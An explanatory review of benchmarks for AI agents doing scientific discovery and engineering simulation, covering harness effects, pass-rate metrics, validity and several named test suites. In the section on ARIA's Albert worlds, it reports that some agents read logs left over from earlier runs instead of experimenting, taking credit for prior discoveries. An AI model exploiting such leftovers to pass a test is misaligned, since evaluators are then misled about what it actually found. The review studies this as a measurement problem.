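# Benchmarks of AI agents on scientific and engineering analysis: simulations, case studies and their limits

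## What these tests consist of and what a score is meant to show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. In a benchmark of scientific or engineering analysis, an AI system receives evidence, works on it for minutes or hours, and submits a conclusion or a set of files for grading. Researchers use the scores to compare systems and track progress. They also use them to argue that AI can do science, as Zhang and Li note in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026). How well a score supports that argument depends on the tasks and the scoring rule.

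### Agents and harnesses

The tests evaluate an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop, writing code or calling tools and reading the results, until it submits an answer. In Zhang and Li's notation, the model produces an action *u* at each step, the computer executes it against the data *E*, and the model receives an observation *o* = Exec(*u*, *E*). After the last step, the model gives an answer *a* = π(*x*, τ), where *x* is the task statement, τ is the record of all actions and observations, and π is the model with everything it learned in training. The data can affect the answer only through the observations, but the model can also use what it already knew without observing anything, so a correct answer alone is not enough to determine how much the data contributed.

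A language model by itself produces only text. The harness (many papers say "scaffold") is the software that runs the model's code, returns the output, keeps track of earlier steps and supplies standing instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who build such tests, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

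The harness can affect a model's score considerably, so a ranking that lists only models is incomplete. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as updating business records and repairing software. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and the worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points out of 100. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another. These were not scientific tasks, and each combination ran only once per task, so the smaller gaps could be partly noise.

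### Three kinds of task

Benchmark authors have found three main ways to test analysis.

- **Discovering the rules of a simulated world.** In the benchmark that Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) present in *DiscoverPhysics*, the agent places test particles in a simulated universe whose forces differ from ours, observes how they move, and submits the law that it thinks governs them.
- **Setting up and running an engineering solver**, which is software that computes physical behaviour numerically. In FoamBench, part of the suite that Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe in *CFDLLMBench*, the agent turns a written description of a fluid flow into input files for the open-source solver OpenFOAM and runs them, and a program compares the result with a reference solution.
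- **Analysing the data of a real study.** In the benchmark of Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026), *BixBench3*, the agent starts from the raw data behind a published biology paper and has to regenerate the data files that the paper's authors produced on the way to their results.

Simulated worlds exist mainly because real experiments are slow and costly. Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *DISCOVERYWORLD*, call real experiments "often prohibitively expensive or infeasible" as a way of testing agents. A simulator computes how a system behaves under rules that the benchmark's designers chose, so they also know the ground truth, meaning what is actually true of the system. Nobody has that knowledge about a real tissue sample. A benchmark built on a published study can only compare the agent's work with the original researchers' conclusions, and Koch and colleagues accept that their benchmark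 inherits any errors those researchers made.

Engineering tasks are different because running simulations is a large part of the engineers' actual work, rather than a stand-in for it.

### The parts of a test

Whatever the kind of task, the same parts recur: a task statement, data or a simulator, tools, a budget, a submission and a scorer.

The task statement specifies what the agent has to do. In BixBench3, it contains general instructions about the computer workspace, the research objective, guidance on method, and a list of required files with their exact locations and formats. Anthropic's guide suggests as a rule of thumb that, with a good statement, two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. It adds that everything the scorer checks should be clear from the statement. Otherwise, an agent can produce the right result and still fail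 because the statement didn't give the required file name.

The agent gets its evidence either from files or from a simulator that generates data on request. In DiscoverPhysics, the agent specifies starting positions, velocities, charges and measurement times, and the simulator returns the particles' movements. The agent's data therefore depend on which experiments it chooses to run.

Tools include a place to run code, the solver if there is one, and sometimes a search engine for scientific papers. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) argue in *AstaBench*, a suite of research tasks, that agents can be compared meaningfully only if they have the same tools. If one agent can search a better collection of papers than another, its higher score may be due to the collection.

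The budget caps the time, money, experiments or tool calls that an agent may use, and readers of benchmark tables tend to overlook it. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, worked out how many of FoamBench's 110 basic cases one agent (Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code) solved under different caps on calls to OpenFOAM's tools. It solved 0.9% with one call, 71.8% with two and 96.4% with up to ten. Most of the first jump occurred because a typical case needs one call to build the mesh (the grid on which the solver computes) and another to run the solver. The rise from 71.8% to 96.4% came from letting the agent read error messages, repair its files and try again, with no change to the model. Spending more money can also raise a score, since, as Bragg and colleagues point out, an agent can improve its accuracy by answering many times and taking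 a majority vote.

An agent may submit a single number, a set of data files, a working simulation or a written report. DiscoverPhysics requires both a short explanation of the world's physics and a Python function that predicts how particles move in it.

The scorer then compares the submission with a reference answer, the answer the benchmark counts as correct (also called the key or gold answer). The scorer is sometimes an ordinary program. For open-ended work, many benchmarks instead use a judge model, a second language model that applies a rubric (a list of criteria, each worth points). Of AstaBench's eleven component benchmarks, six use judge models and five use programs. Programs are cheap to run and give the same verdict every time, according to Anthropic's guide, but they can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Judge models handle varied answers better, but their verdicts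 can change from one run to the next, and someone has to check them against the judgments of human experts.

### Reading a pass rate

Most published results are pass rates, the share of tasks or runs that meet the benchmark's threshold for success. In August 2026 the team behind Terminal-Bench, a series of tests in which agents work through a computer's command line, released Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, with 70 tasks taken from researchers' own workflows. Each agent attempted each task three times, making 210 runs per agent. The top score at release was 30.0%, or 63 successful runs, by Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. A later leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 68.1% in Codex, plus or minus 3.2 points.

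A BixBench3 score is an average over 20 tasks. For each task, Koch and colleagues calculate the share of requested files that have a similarity score of at least 0.80 when compared with the published ones, a threshold they chose with the help of domain experts. GPT-5.6 Sol led the benchmark in August 2026 with 0.48, which means that an average of 48% of the requested files per task met this threshold, not that the model reproduced 48% of the studies.

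An agent's results can vary from run to run, so a benchmark score may be the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, written pass@*k*, or the chance that all *k* succeed, written pass^*k*. An agent that passes a task 75% of the time has about a 98% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, and about a 42% chance of passing all three (0.75³). The first figure may be enough for a scientist who can recognise a good result, but one who plans to trust the output without checking it needs something closer to the second.

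### How the tests developed

Machines did experiments before language models existed, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to the "Robot Scientist" of 2004, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. Tests of language models began with sets of questions about scientific knowledge. Researchers kept writing harder ones, such as GPQA (2023), which has 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. ScienceWorld (2022) had already put agents into a text-based environment where they had to carry out elementary-school science tasks, such as freezing water. DiscoveryWorld followed in 2024 with simulated problems that require a whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment. The tests of 2025 included BixBench, which has short analyses of biological data; *FEABench* (2025), in which models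 operate the commercial solver COMSOL; CFDLLMBench; and AstaBench. The tests of 2026 are longer and broader. They include DiscoverPhysics, BixBench3, Terminal-Bench-Science and, in October, *SimuVerity* (2026), whose 101 tasks across ten engineering fields require agents to build working models in the simulation software Simulink.

### From a score to a claim

Someone who reads a benchmark score usually wants to know something that nobody measured. The reasoning runs through three statements:

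1. The agent passed these tasks.
2. The agent can analyse data.
3. The agent will do well in my laboratory.

Only the first is an observation. The second is about an ability, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes this kind of ability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. The third is a forecast. Researchers who study measurement have names for the ways in which each of these steps can hold or fail.

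A test has **face validity** if, at first glance, its tasks look like data analysis to somebody who knows the field. This is worth having, but it is not evidence of how an agent got its answers.

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure, and so whether statement 2 follows from statement 1. The idea comes from psychological testing in the 1950s, and Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) urged the makers of machine-learning benchmarks to take it up in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. An agent may pass without analysing anything because it remembers the answer. Zhang and Li therefore state the claim behind a data-analysis score very narrowly, as the claim that an agent that gets the answer right has worked it out from the files it was given on that occasion. A capable agent may also fail for some irrelevant reason.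 One standard check is whether scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability, and much less with scores on tests of something else.

**Ecological validity** is how closely the test tasks resemble the work they stand for, and the step from 2 to 3 relies partly on it. BixBench3 is realistic in that the agent has to handle raw data averaging 67 gigabytes per task, much as a working biologist would. It is less realistic in that the prompt names the tools, parameters and filtering rules to use. The prompt specifies these because an agent that chose a different but equally sound method would produce files that the scorer could not fairly compare with the published ones. Koch and colleagues conclude that success shows agents can begin to carry out a specified analysis, but not that they can decide which analyses are worth doing.

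**Predictive validity** concerns the whole distance from 1 to 3. It is how well scores predict separately measured performance on real work; *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines it in much the same way. A reader can judge ecological validity by inspecting how lifelike the tasks are, but predictive validity requires a second set of measurements. A test can have either one without the other.

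Writers use the terms for validity differently. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), for instance, pairs ecological validity with "external validity", meaning how well results carry over to real performance. Many writers treat all of these as aspects of construct validity, broadly defined.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well language-model benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. The reviewers coded each paper for the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure, the task chosen to represent it, the metric used to score the task, and the claim made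 about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number.

| Stage | What Bean and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon | 78.2% of papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Task | Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks; 12.3% took their items only from datasets that were readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part |
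| Metric | 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and 17.1% a judge model; only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results |
| Claim | 53.4% gave evidence for construct validity; 32.4% included a comparison with humans |

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. The exact percentages call for some caution, because on the 46 papers that two reviewers coded, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks from company laboratories and specialist journals, so its findings can't be assumed to apply to the agent benchmarks of 2025 and 2026.

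Its recommendations do apply to them, though. Bean and colleagues advise authors to define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, sample tasks representatively, state the limits of any reused data, guard against test items leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse errors, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity. Measuring only one phenomenon is hard. Claude Opus 5 scored well on most of BixBench3 but put some of its files in the wrong format on three tasks, which pulled its average down to 0.41. A laboratory may well care whether an agent can follow a format, but that is a different skill from analysing biological data, and the average combines the two.

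The Terminal-Bench tasks are also not a representative sample of scientists' work. The team received 920 task proposals and kept 70, and its reviewers rejected tasks that the best current systems could already solve easily. This is a sensible way to build a test that separates strong agents from weak ones, but it means that Claude Opus 5's score of 30.0% does not estimate the share of scientists' workflows it could complete, which may have been much higher.

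## Simulated worlds whose rules the agent must discover

The designers of a simulated world write its rules, so they can check an agent's theory against those rules rather than a published study. They can also choose rules that don't exist in nature, so an agent can't simply remember them. But simulated worlds lack the complexity of real systems.

### Building a world and running a session

Designers begin by choosing a hidden law. For DiscoverPhysics, Wiemann and colleagues wrote 22 worlds of particles that push or pull on one another. The size of the force between two particles is a function *F*(*r*, *q*₁, *q*₂, *t*) of their distance, their charges and, in some worlds, the time. "Charge" here means any property that determines how a particle produces or responds to a force, as mass does for gravity. Each particle has a separate charge for each role, so a designer can make a probe that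 responds to the force without affecting other particles. In one world the force fades exponentially at long range. In another it reverses direction periodically, and in the dark-matter world ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones.

The simulator computes exact paths, and Wiemann and colleagues then add random errors to the positions it reports, at a level of 5% relative to the variation in the test particles' positions. The paths used for scoring don't include these errors, so an agent doesn't lose marks for failing to predict them.

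In the simplest worlds, one particle is fixed at the origin. The agent chooses that particle's strength, a second particle's inertia, starting position and velocity, and when to measure. In the dark-matter world, the agent can only place five probes and see where they go. The published sample runs allow up to 16 rounds, each of which can contain several experiments. The agent can also propose a law with unknown constants and have a program fit them to the data so far.

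At the start, the agent learns that the laws of physics may differ from ours, but nothing about the force or hidden particles. It submits its written explanation and Python function when the rounds run out, or earlier if it is satisfied. The function may leave up to five constants open, and the scoring program fits them to the agent's data before testing the function. The agent therefore has to find the correct form of the law, but not the exact values of those constants.

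### Why the choice of experiment matters

Suppose an agent suspects that a force falls either as 1/*r*^1.5 or as 1/*r*^2. If the two laws agree at *r* = 1, they compare like this at other distances:

| Distance *r* | 1/*r*^1.5 | 1/*r*^2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.2 | 0.761 | 0.694 | 1.095 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.250 | 1.414 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 2.000 |

Suppose each measurement of the force has an independent random error of 5%. The agent doesn't know the overall strength of the force, so it has to compare measurements at two distances. If it measures at 1 and at *R*, its estimate of the exponent is ln(*F*₁/*F*ᵣ)/ln *R*, where *F*ᵣ is the force at *R*, with a standard error of about √2 × 0.05/ln *R*. For *R* = 1.2 the standard error is 0.39. The two candidate exponents are 0.5 apart, or 1.3 standard errors, so the agent can hardly distinguish them. For *R*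 = 4 the standard error is 0.05 and the candidates are almost ten standard errors apart, so a single pair of measurements is enough. An agent that stayed between 1 and 1.2 would need about 58 times as many measurements for the same precision, because (ln 4/ln 1.2)² ≈ 58.

Agents do make mistakes of this kind. In one sample output that Wiemann and colleagues published, the model DeepSeek-R1 proposed a 1/*r*^1.5 law in a world where the force is screened, meaning that it fades exponentially, with a characteristic length of 2. For a screened field in two dimensions, the force falls roughly as 1/*r*^1.3 near *r* = 1, as 1/*r*^1.7 near *r* = 2 and as 1/*r*^2.6 near *r* = 4. An agent that measured the force only between *r* = 1 and *r* = 2 would find a power of about 1.5, but measuring at *r* = 4 as well would show that no single power fits.

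The timing of measurements can matter just as much. Claude Opus 4.7 explored the world with the reversing force in two runs that differed only in their random seed. In the first, it noticed oscillating velocities, switched to much longer measurements, found that the force changed with time, and submitted the right law after four rounds. In the second, it guessed a 1/*r* force from the early motion, then chose shorter and shorter measurement times that were too brief to reveal the oscillation. It submitted the wrong law after five rounds, with eleven left.

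Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, builds an agent that chooses experiments by a standard statistical rule. It picks the experiment χ that maximises *I*(*M*; *Y*ᵪ | *D*), the information that the result *Y*ᵪ is expected to provide about which candidate law *M* is true, given the data *D* so far. In practice, the agent looks for an experiment for which the candidates' predictions differ strongly. The rule can't help if the true law isn't among the candidates, so when none of them fits, the agent prompts a language model to propose new ones.

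Wiemann and colleagues repeated some sessions with randomly placed particles to test whether agents benefit from choosing their own experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose. The open-weight models did about as well with random experiments, which suggests that they made little use of being able to choose.

### Prediction and explanation

DiscoverPhysics has two scores. The first, a normalised error, is the mean squared distance between the predicted and true positions of test particles in runs the agent never saw, divided by a measure of how much those particles move. For the second, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.6) marks the agent's explanation out of 10 against an expert-written rubric, and the mark becomes a score between 0 and 1. In the screened world, for example, an explanation that recognises a static attraction but treats it as an ordinary power law gets 4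 to 6 out of 10. An attempt passes if the normalised error is below 0.1 and the explanation score is at least 0.9. Wiemann and colleagues concede that both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

Low prediction error doesn't show that an agent has found the right law, because a wrong law can also predict well. Murphy gives an example from a benchmark of enzyme reactions. In one task, the true reaction rate depended only on the amount of enzyme and the concentration of one ingredient. After 15 experiments, a competing system called LLM-AutoSciLab returned a formula that also included temperature, raised to the power 0.275. Going from 290 to 320 kelvin changes that factor by less than 3%, so the formula's error was 0.018, well below the pass threshold of 0.05. A chemist who read the formula would still wrongly conclude that temperature affects the reaction.

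An explanation alone isn't enough either. "Something screens the force at long range" may sound right to a judge even though it doesn't predict any orbits, whereas a function has to output numbers.

These were some of the results in May 2026:

| Model | Explanation score | Normalised error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
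| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The strongest agents passed half of the worlds when given five attempts, but with one attempt the best agent passed only about a quarter. GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. After four rounds, its predictions kept improving but its explanations didn't. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then refine its constants. Both models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or extra dimensions.

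The explanation score can also be wrong. In one world, the hidden rule is a "fractional Laplacian", a modified form of the equation behind ordinary gravity. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square force and predicted the test paths almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.0005. The judge gave its explanation 0.5 because it had missed the modified equation. Yet in two dimensions, one version of that equation (with the power ½) produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. Qwen3.5 had estimated 0.16. If this is the version in the simulator, the agent found the right force and lost half its marks for not naming the equation that the designers started from, and no experiment in that world could have distinguished the two descriptions. Murphy scores only predictions because of a related problem, that different hidden mechanisms can produce much the same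 results even when an experimenter intervenes.

Later work has raised the scores by changing the harness. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 keep several rival causal models, record each one's prediction before every experiment, and revise those that failed. GPT-5.5's single-attempt pass rate rose from 7.3% to 56.4%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, since they appear to cover only the 11 worlds whose definitions and rubrics are public. The harness also lists "add a hidden variable" as a possible revision, which may be a useful hint in worlds with invisible particles.

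In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report results from November with a harness that keeps a tree of hypotheses and the evidence for and against each. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the harness cut the normalised prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012 and raised the single-attempt pass rate from 6.1% to 15.2%, but the average explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. Neither study ran the strongest models of late 2026, so the best results now possible on DiscoverPhysics could be much better than these.

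### Altered laws as a guard against recall

DiscoveryWorld, the 2024 benchmark of Jansen and colleagues, simulates realistic but simplified science, so background knowledge remains useful. It has eight themes at three levels of difficulty, with five versions of each, for 120 tasks in total. In one, the agent has to get a reactor working by discovering that a crystal's resonance frequency is 96 times its density reading plus 102. The details change between versions, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve the next. Jansen and colleagues score whether the agent completed the task, took the relevant steps, and stated the relationship. An agent that got the reactor running by trial and error would score well on completion but badly on stating the relationship. The benchmark also includes ten sets of simpler tasks, such as moving around and using instruments, to help tell whether an agent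 is bad at science or just bad at operating in the simulated world.

Textbook laws need stronger protection against recall, since they appear in every language model's training data. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes 12 known laws, so an agent that recites the textbook version gets the task wrong. It writes each law as a tree of operations, then alters an operator or a number in it. Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*^2, and a single change could turn the 2 into a 3. The benchmark then adjusts the units of the law's constant so that the equation still makes physical sense. An easy law is one or two changes away from the original, and the medium and hard laws each add one or two more.

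This produced 108 laws, each of which appears in three settings, making 324 tasks. In the easiest setting, the agent chooses the inputs and sees the law's output directly. In the others, the law is part of a larger system, so the agent may see an object's motion rather than the force on it and has to work backwards using equations it is given. The main score is symbolic accuracy, the share of submitted equations that are mathematically equivalent to the hidden law, ignoring the values of constants. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 75.9% overall, with 90.3% on easy laws in the direct setting and 40.3% on hard laws in the most complex setting.

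The newest results, measured by Yu and colleagues in November 2026, are for smaller models. Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 66.5% in a simple harness and 72.1% in the team's own harness, but it solved only 16.7% of the hardest tasks. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 37.7% in the simple harness, below the older Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite at 46.6%.

Tools don't always help either. When Zheng and colleagues let agents write and run code, GPT-4.1 rose from 5.8% to 18.9%, but o4-mini fell from 47.8% to 45.1%. They found that stronger models tended to stop exploring too soon and use the code to refine the formula they already had. The drop for o4-mini is only 2.7 points, but other studies report related failures. Yu and colleagues classified the errors in 243 NewtonBench runs by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In 25.1% of them the agent made claims that its own data didn't support, and in 15.7% it recognised conflicting evidence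 but kept its hypothesis anyway. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes agents that come up with a good law and then submit a worse one.

Altering a law prevents an agent from quoting it, but the agent can still start from the textbook formula and try other exponents. Wiemann and colleagues object that NewtonBench largely keeps the original form of each law and tells the agent which variables matter, while real breakthroughs often depend on working that out. Zheng and colleagues also published all the altered laws, so future models may be trained on them and learn to quote them. Wiemann and colleagues keep 11 of their 22 worlds private for this reason.

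Other benchmarks deal with prior knowledge differently. In *PhysGym*, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) vary how much background information the agent gets, which lets them measure how much that information contributes. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes simulated rooms that each change one law of physics, and a control room where physics is normal and a grey tile on the floor does nothing. The control room can show whether an agent reports strange physics only because it expects it, which a benchmark made up entirely of strange worlds could not show.

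*Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents SciGym, in which the hidden rules are reactions in a biological network. Such a network is a list of reactions that produce and consume molecules. The agent gets a network with some reactions missing and has to recover them by running simulated experiments. If the full network turns A into B and B into C, for example, the agent might see C appear when no reaction in its list produces it. The scorer compares the completed network with the original under altered conditions. This is a better check than comparing them under normal conditions, where two different networks can behave alike because one route makes up for the absence of another.

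### ARIA's Albert worlds and the Alloy test

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, built simulated worlds to test whether AI could discover rules it had never seen. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe a harness called Albert, in which a model plays several roles. A theorist proposes hypotheses, a director picks one to test, and a technician runs the experiment. Albert can work for up to 24 hours in each of five worlds: chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules and three to six instruments. ARIA keeps the rules secret so they don't end up in training data.

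In June 2026, GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

Two scoring choices make these results look better than those of a typical run. First, Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. An agent with an independent 50% chance of finding each of five rules would find 2.5 in an average run, but its best of three runs would average about 3.4, raising its score from 0.50 to 0.68. A scientist investigating a real system couldn't pick out the best run this way, because they would have no list of the true rules.

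Second, the scoring does not penalize false rules. Rowstron and Chadha point out that a model that finds three rules and invents two others may score the same as one that finds three and invents none. The second model is much more useful to a laboratory, because each false rule could lead to months of wasted work. Rowstron and Chadha hope to add a penalty in a later version.

Another, more basic problem in early runs was that some agents could see logs or folders left over from previous attempts, and they tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence and nothing in the set-up kept agents away from them. But the runs were no longer independent, and a model could get credit for another model's discoveries. The team now isolates each run and restricts what an agent can carry over. Any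 benchmark that repeats its tasks needs the same precaution, and a reader can't tell from a score alone whether the designers took it.

In ARIA's second test, Alloy, the agent looks for a good material rather than a law. It sets the amounts of 40 base compounds and gets noisy measurements of four properties, such as hardness and conductivity. Every experiment after the first 15 reduces its score. The final material is scored on its true properties, so a lucky measurement doesn't raise the score.

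Rowstron and Chadha ran each model 50 times in each of four configurations, which varied whether the model could write code and whether it had a memory of strategies from earlier runs. They kept exact amounts out of the memory so that it wouldn't leak answers. Neither code nor memory reliably improved the scores. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 also often wrote large search programs that ran out of time or computer memory.

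### What simulated worlds leave out

In *Science sandboxes for AI scientists*, the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, sorts sources of experimental feedback into three types. A "wet" source is a physical experiment, a "damp" one is a model trained on real data, and a "dry" one is a set of invented rules. Only dry sources have an exact ground truth, but they are less complex than the real world. Nearly all the worlds in this section are dry.

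The rules of these simulated worlds are few and complete. A DiscoverPhysics world typically has no more than about 35 particles and no faulty instruments, and once the agent has found the law, only random noise remains unexplained. Real data always include something the analyst's explanation doesn't cover, and the analyst has to decide whether it comes from a bad sensor, a data error or a mechanism nobody has thought of. The benchmark's designers also chose the rules, so an agent that knows what physicists find interesting might guess "hidden particles" before the evidence justifies it. Synthetic datasets, which designers generate in advance from known rules, have the same limits.

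Experiments in most of these worlds also require few resources and give immediate results. In DiscoverPhysics, for example, a bad experiment uses up one of the agent's 16 rounds. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) introduces a benchmark where a bad choice takes up half a year of simulated time.

The agent runs four greenhouse compartments for 365 days. A crop takes 180 days, so each compartment can grow about two in that time. Before planting, the agent fixes six settings, including temperature, carbon dioxide and hours of artificial light. After that it can only let the crop grow or destroy it. The agent gets sensor readings as the crop grows, but learns the profit only at harvest. It also doesn't know the properties of the crop variety and the building, which differ from site to site. At the end of the year it recommends one set of settings. Its score is the average profit per square metre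 that those settings would earn over three years of weather it has never seen.

Ding and Feng fixed the models, prompts, statistical tests and number of sites before the main run, then tested three low-cost models on 48 new sites. They compared the models with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that builds a statistical model of how settings affect results and uses it to choose the next trial. The optimiser's recommendations earned an average of €33.62 per square metre. GLM-5.3 Flash earned €29.62, MiMo V2.6 Flash €28.90 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash €28.02. A standard grower's setting, with no experiments, earned €29.34.

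The optimiser had a head start, however. It began from the standard setting, which the models didn't know, and its statistical model had already been fitted to simulated crops from other sites. Ding and Feng had each model recommend settings before its first experiment, so it is possible to split the gap into two parts:

| Model | Shortfall against the optimiser (€/m²) | Due to a worse starting point | Due to improving less during the year |
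|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.60 | 3.98 | 1.63 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 4.71 | 2.48 | 2.23 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3.99 | 0.99 | 3.01 |

Because of rounding, the parts don't add up exactly. Most of DeepSeek's shortfall existed before it planted anything, while GLM started close to the standard setting but gained little from its experiments. The optimiser's prior knowledge seems to have mattered a lot, since a plain version without it scored €7.30 below the standard setting in a pilot on eight sites.

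The models also made little use of the freedom to schedule their experiments. In at least 94% of the campaigns in which they could read the sensors during the season, they waited for the first crops to finish before planting more, so those readings couldn't affect what they planted. This apparently poor planning may not have hurt their results much, since the optimiser did stagger its crops and use the readings, and it did no better with them than without them.

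The size of the gap depends on details of the set-up and on the simulator's assumptions. After the first part of the run, Ding and Feng found that a program had been receiving the settings in the wrong order, which affected the optimiser far more than the models. Correcting this raised the optimiser's average from €31.10 to €33.62 and widened GLM's shortfall from a statistically insignificant €1.43 to €3.99. When they raised the rate at which heat passes through the side walls on 16 sites, MiMo went from €3.04 behind the optimiser to €0.30 ahead. Ding and Feng haven't calibrated the simulator to a real greenhouse, and its temperature and humidity failed a check against outside data.

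These results are weak evidence about stronger models. DeepSeek ran without its reasoning mode, GLM could use at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning per call, and a campaign cost between five and eight cents. A stronger model might know a sensible grower's setting from the start, which would remove much of DeepSeek's shortfall, or it might plan its plantings better. Ding and Feng suggest giving agents the optimiser's starting point as a next test, and they have kept the details of the 48 sites secret so that others can try it with better models.

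## Engineering simulation tasks: from a file that runs to a result that is right

In the simulated worlds of the previous section, the agent has to find the governing law. An engineer usually knows the law already, and a solver such as OpenFOAM has the equations built in. The hard part is describing a physical situation to the solver correctly and then deciding whether to believe the output.

### What an engineer does with a solver

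Suppose an engineer wants to know how air flows over a step in the floor of a duct. The work has six stages:

1. Geometry: define the shape of the duct and the step.
2. Mesh: divide the space into small cells. The solver calculates velocity and pressure cell by cell, so smaller cells capture more detail but take longer to compute.
3. Boundary conditions: specify what happens at the edges, such as how fast the air enters and whether it sticks to the walls.
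4. Numerical settings: choose the time step, the approximations the solver uses, and often a turbulence model, which stands in for eddies too small for the mesh.
5. Run the solver.
6. Post-processing: extract the quantity of interest, such as the force on the step.

Finite element analysis, the standard method for calculating stress and heat in solid objects, follows much the same stages in programs such as COMSOL and Abaqus.

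In OpenFOAM, these choices go into six or seven text files per case, about 300 to 600 lines in total. Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) note in *Foam-Agent 2.0* that even a missing field or inconsistent units can crash the solver. After a crash, the engineer at least knows that something is wrong, but many other mistakes produce no error message.

### From a tutorial to a test case

Somasekharan and colleagues built the basic part of FoamBench from 11 of OpenFOAM's official tutorials, including one on flow over a step. They made ten variations of each by changing values such as the inlet velocity or the viscosity. Each of the 110 cases has a short written request and a complete set of human-made files, which the scorer runs to get the reference solution.

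The request for one of the step cases specifies the solver, the inlet conditions, the time step and the final time, but not the height of the step or the length of the duct. Somasekharan and colleagues left out most of the geometry because they assumed that an agent would look it up in the tutorial. The task is therefore mostly to find the right tutorial and change the right settings.

Another 16 cases, called FoamBench Advanced, have no matching tutorial. In one, the agent has to simulate turbulent flow past a diamond-shaped obstacle. It is given the size of the channel, the position of the diamond and a limit of 10,000 cells, and has to design the mesh itself.

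*FEM-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can write finite element code at the level of a first graduate course, rather than operate existing software. In *SimBench* (2024), a model works over several turns of conversation to build and then modify a "digital twin", a simulated counterpart of a physical machine such as a rover. A judge model with access to reference code and software documentation scores the code against a rubric.

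### Five meanings of success

A benchmark can count a simulation as successful for very different reasons:

| Criterion | Typical check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The case runs | The solver finishes without an error | The shape, material or boundary conditions |
| It converges | The numerical solution settles down and barely changes on a finer mesh | It may be an accurate solution to the wrong problem |
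| It matches a reference | The fields, or one key number, fall within a tolerance | The reference may be inaccurate, or the match accidental |
| It is physically valid | It agrees with experiments, exact solutions or conservation laws | The design may still perform badly |
| It meets the design requirement | Performance stays within limits across the specified conditions | The requirements may omit a condition that matters in use |

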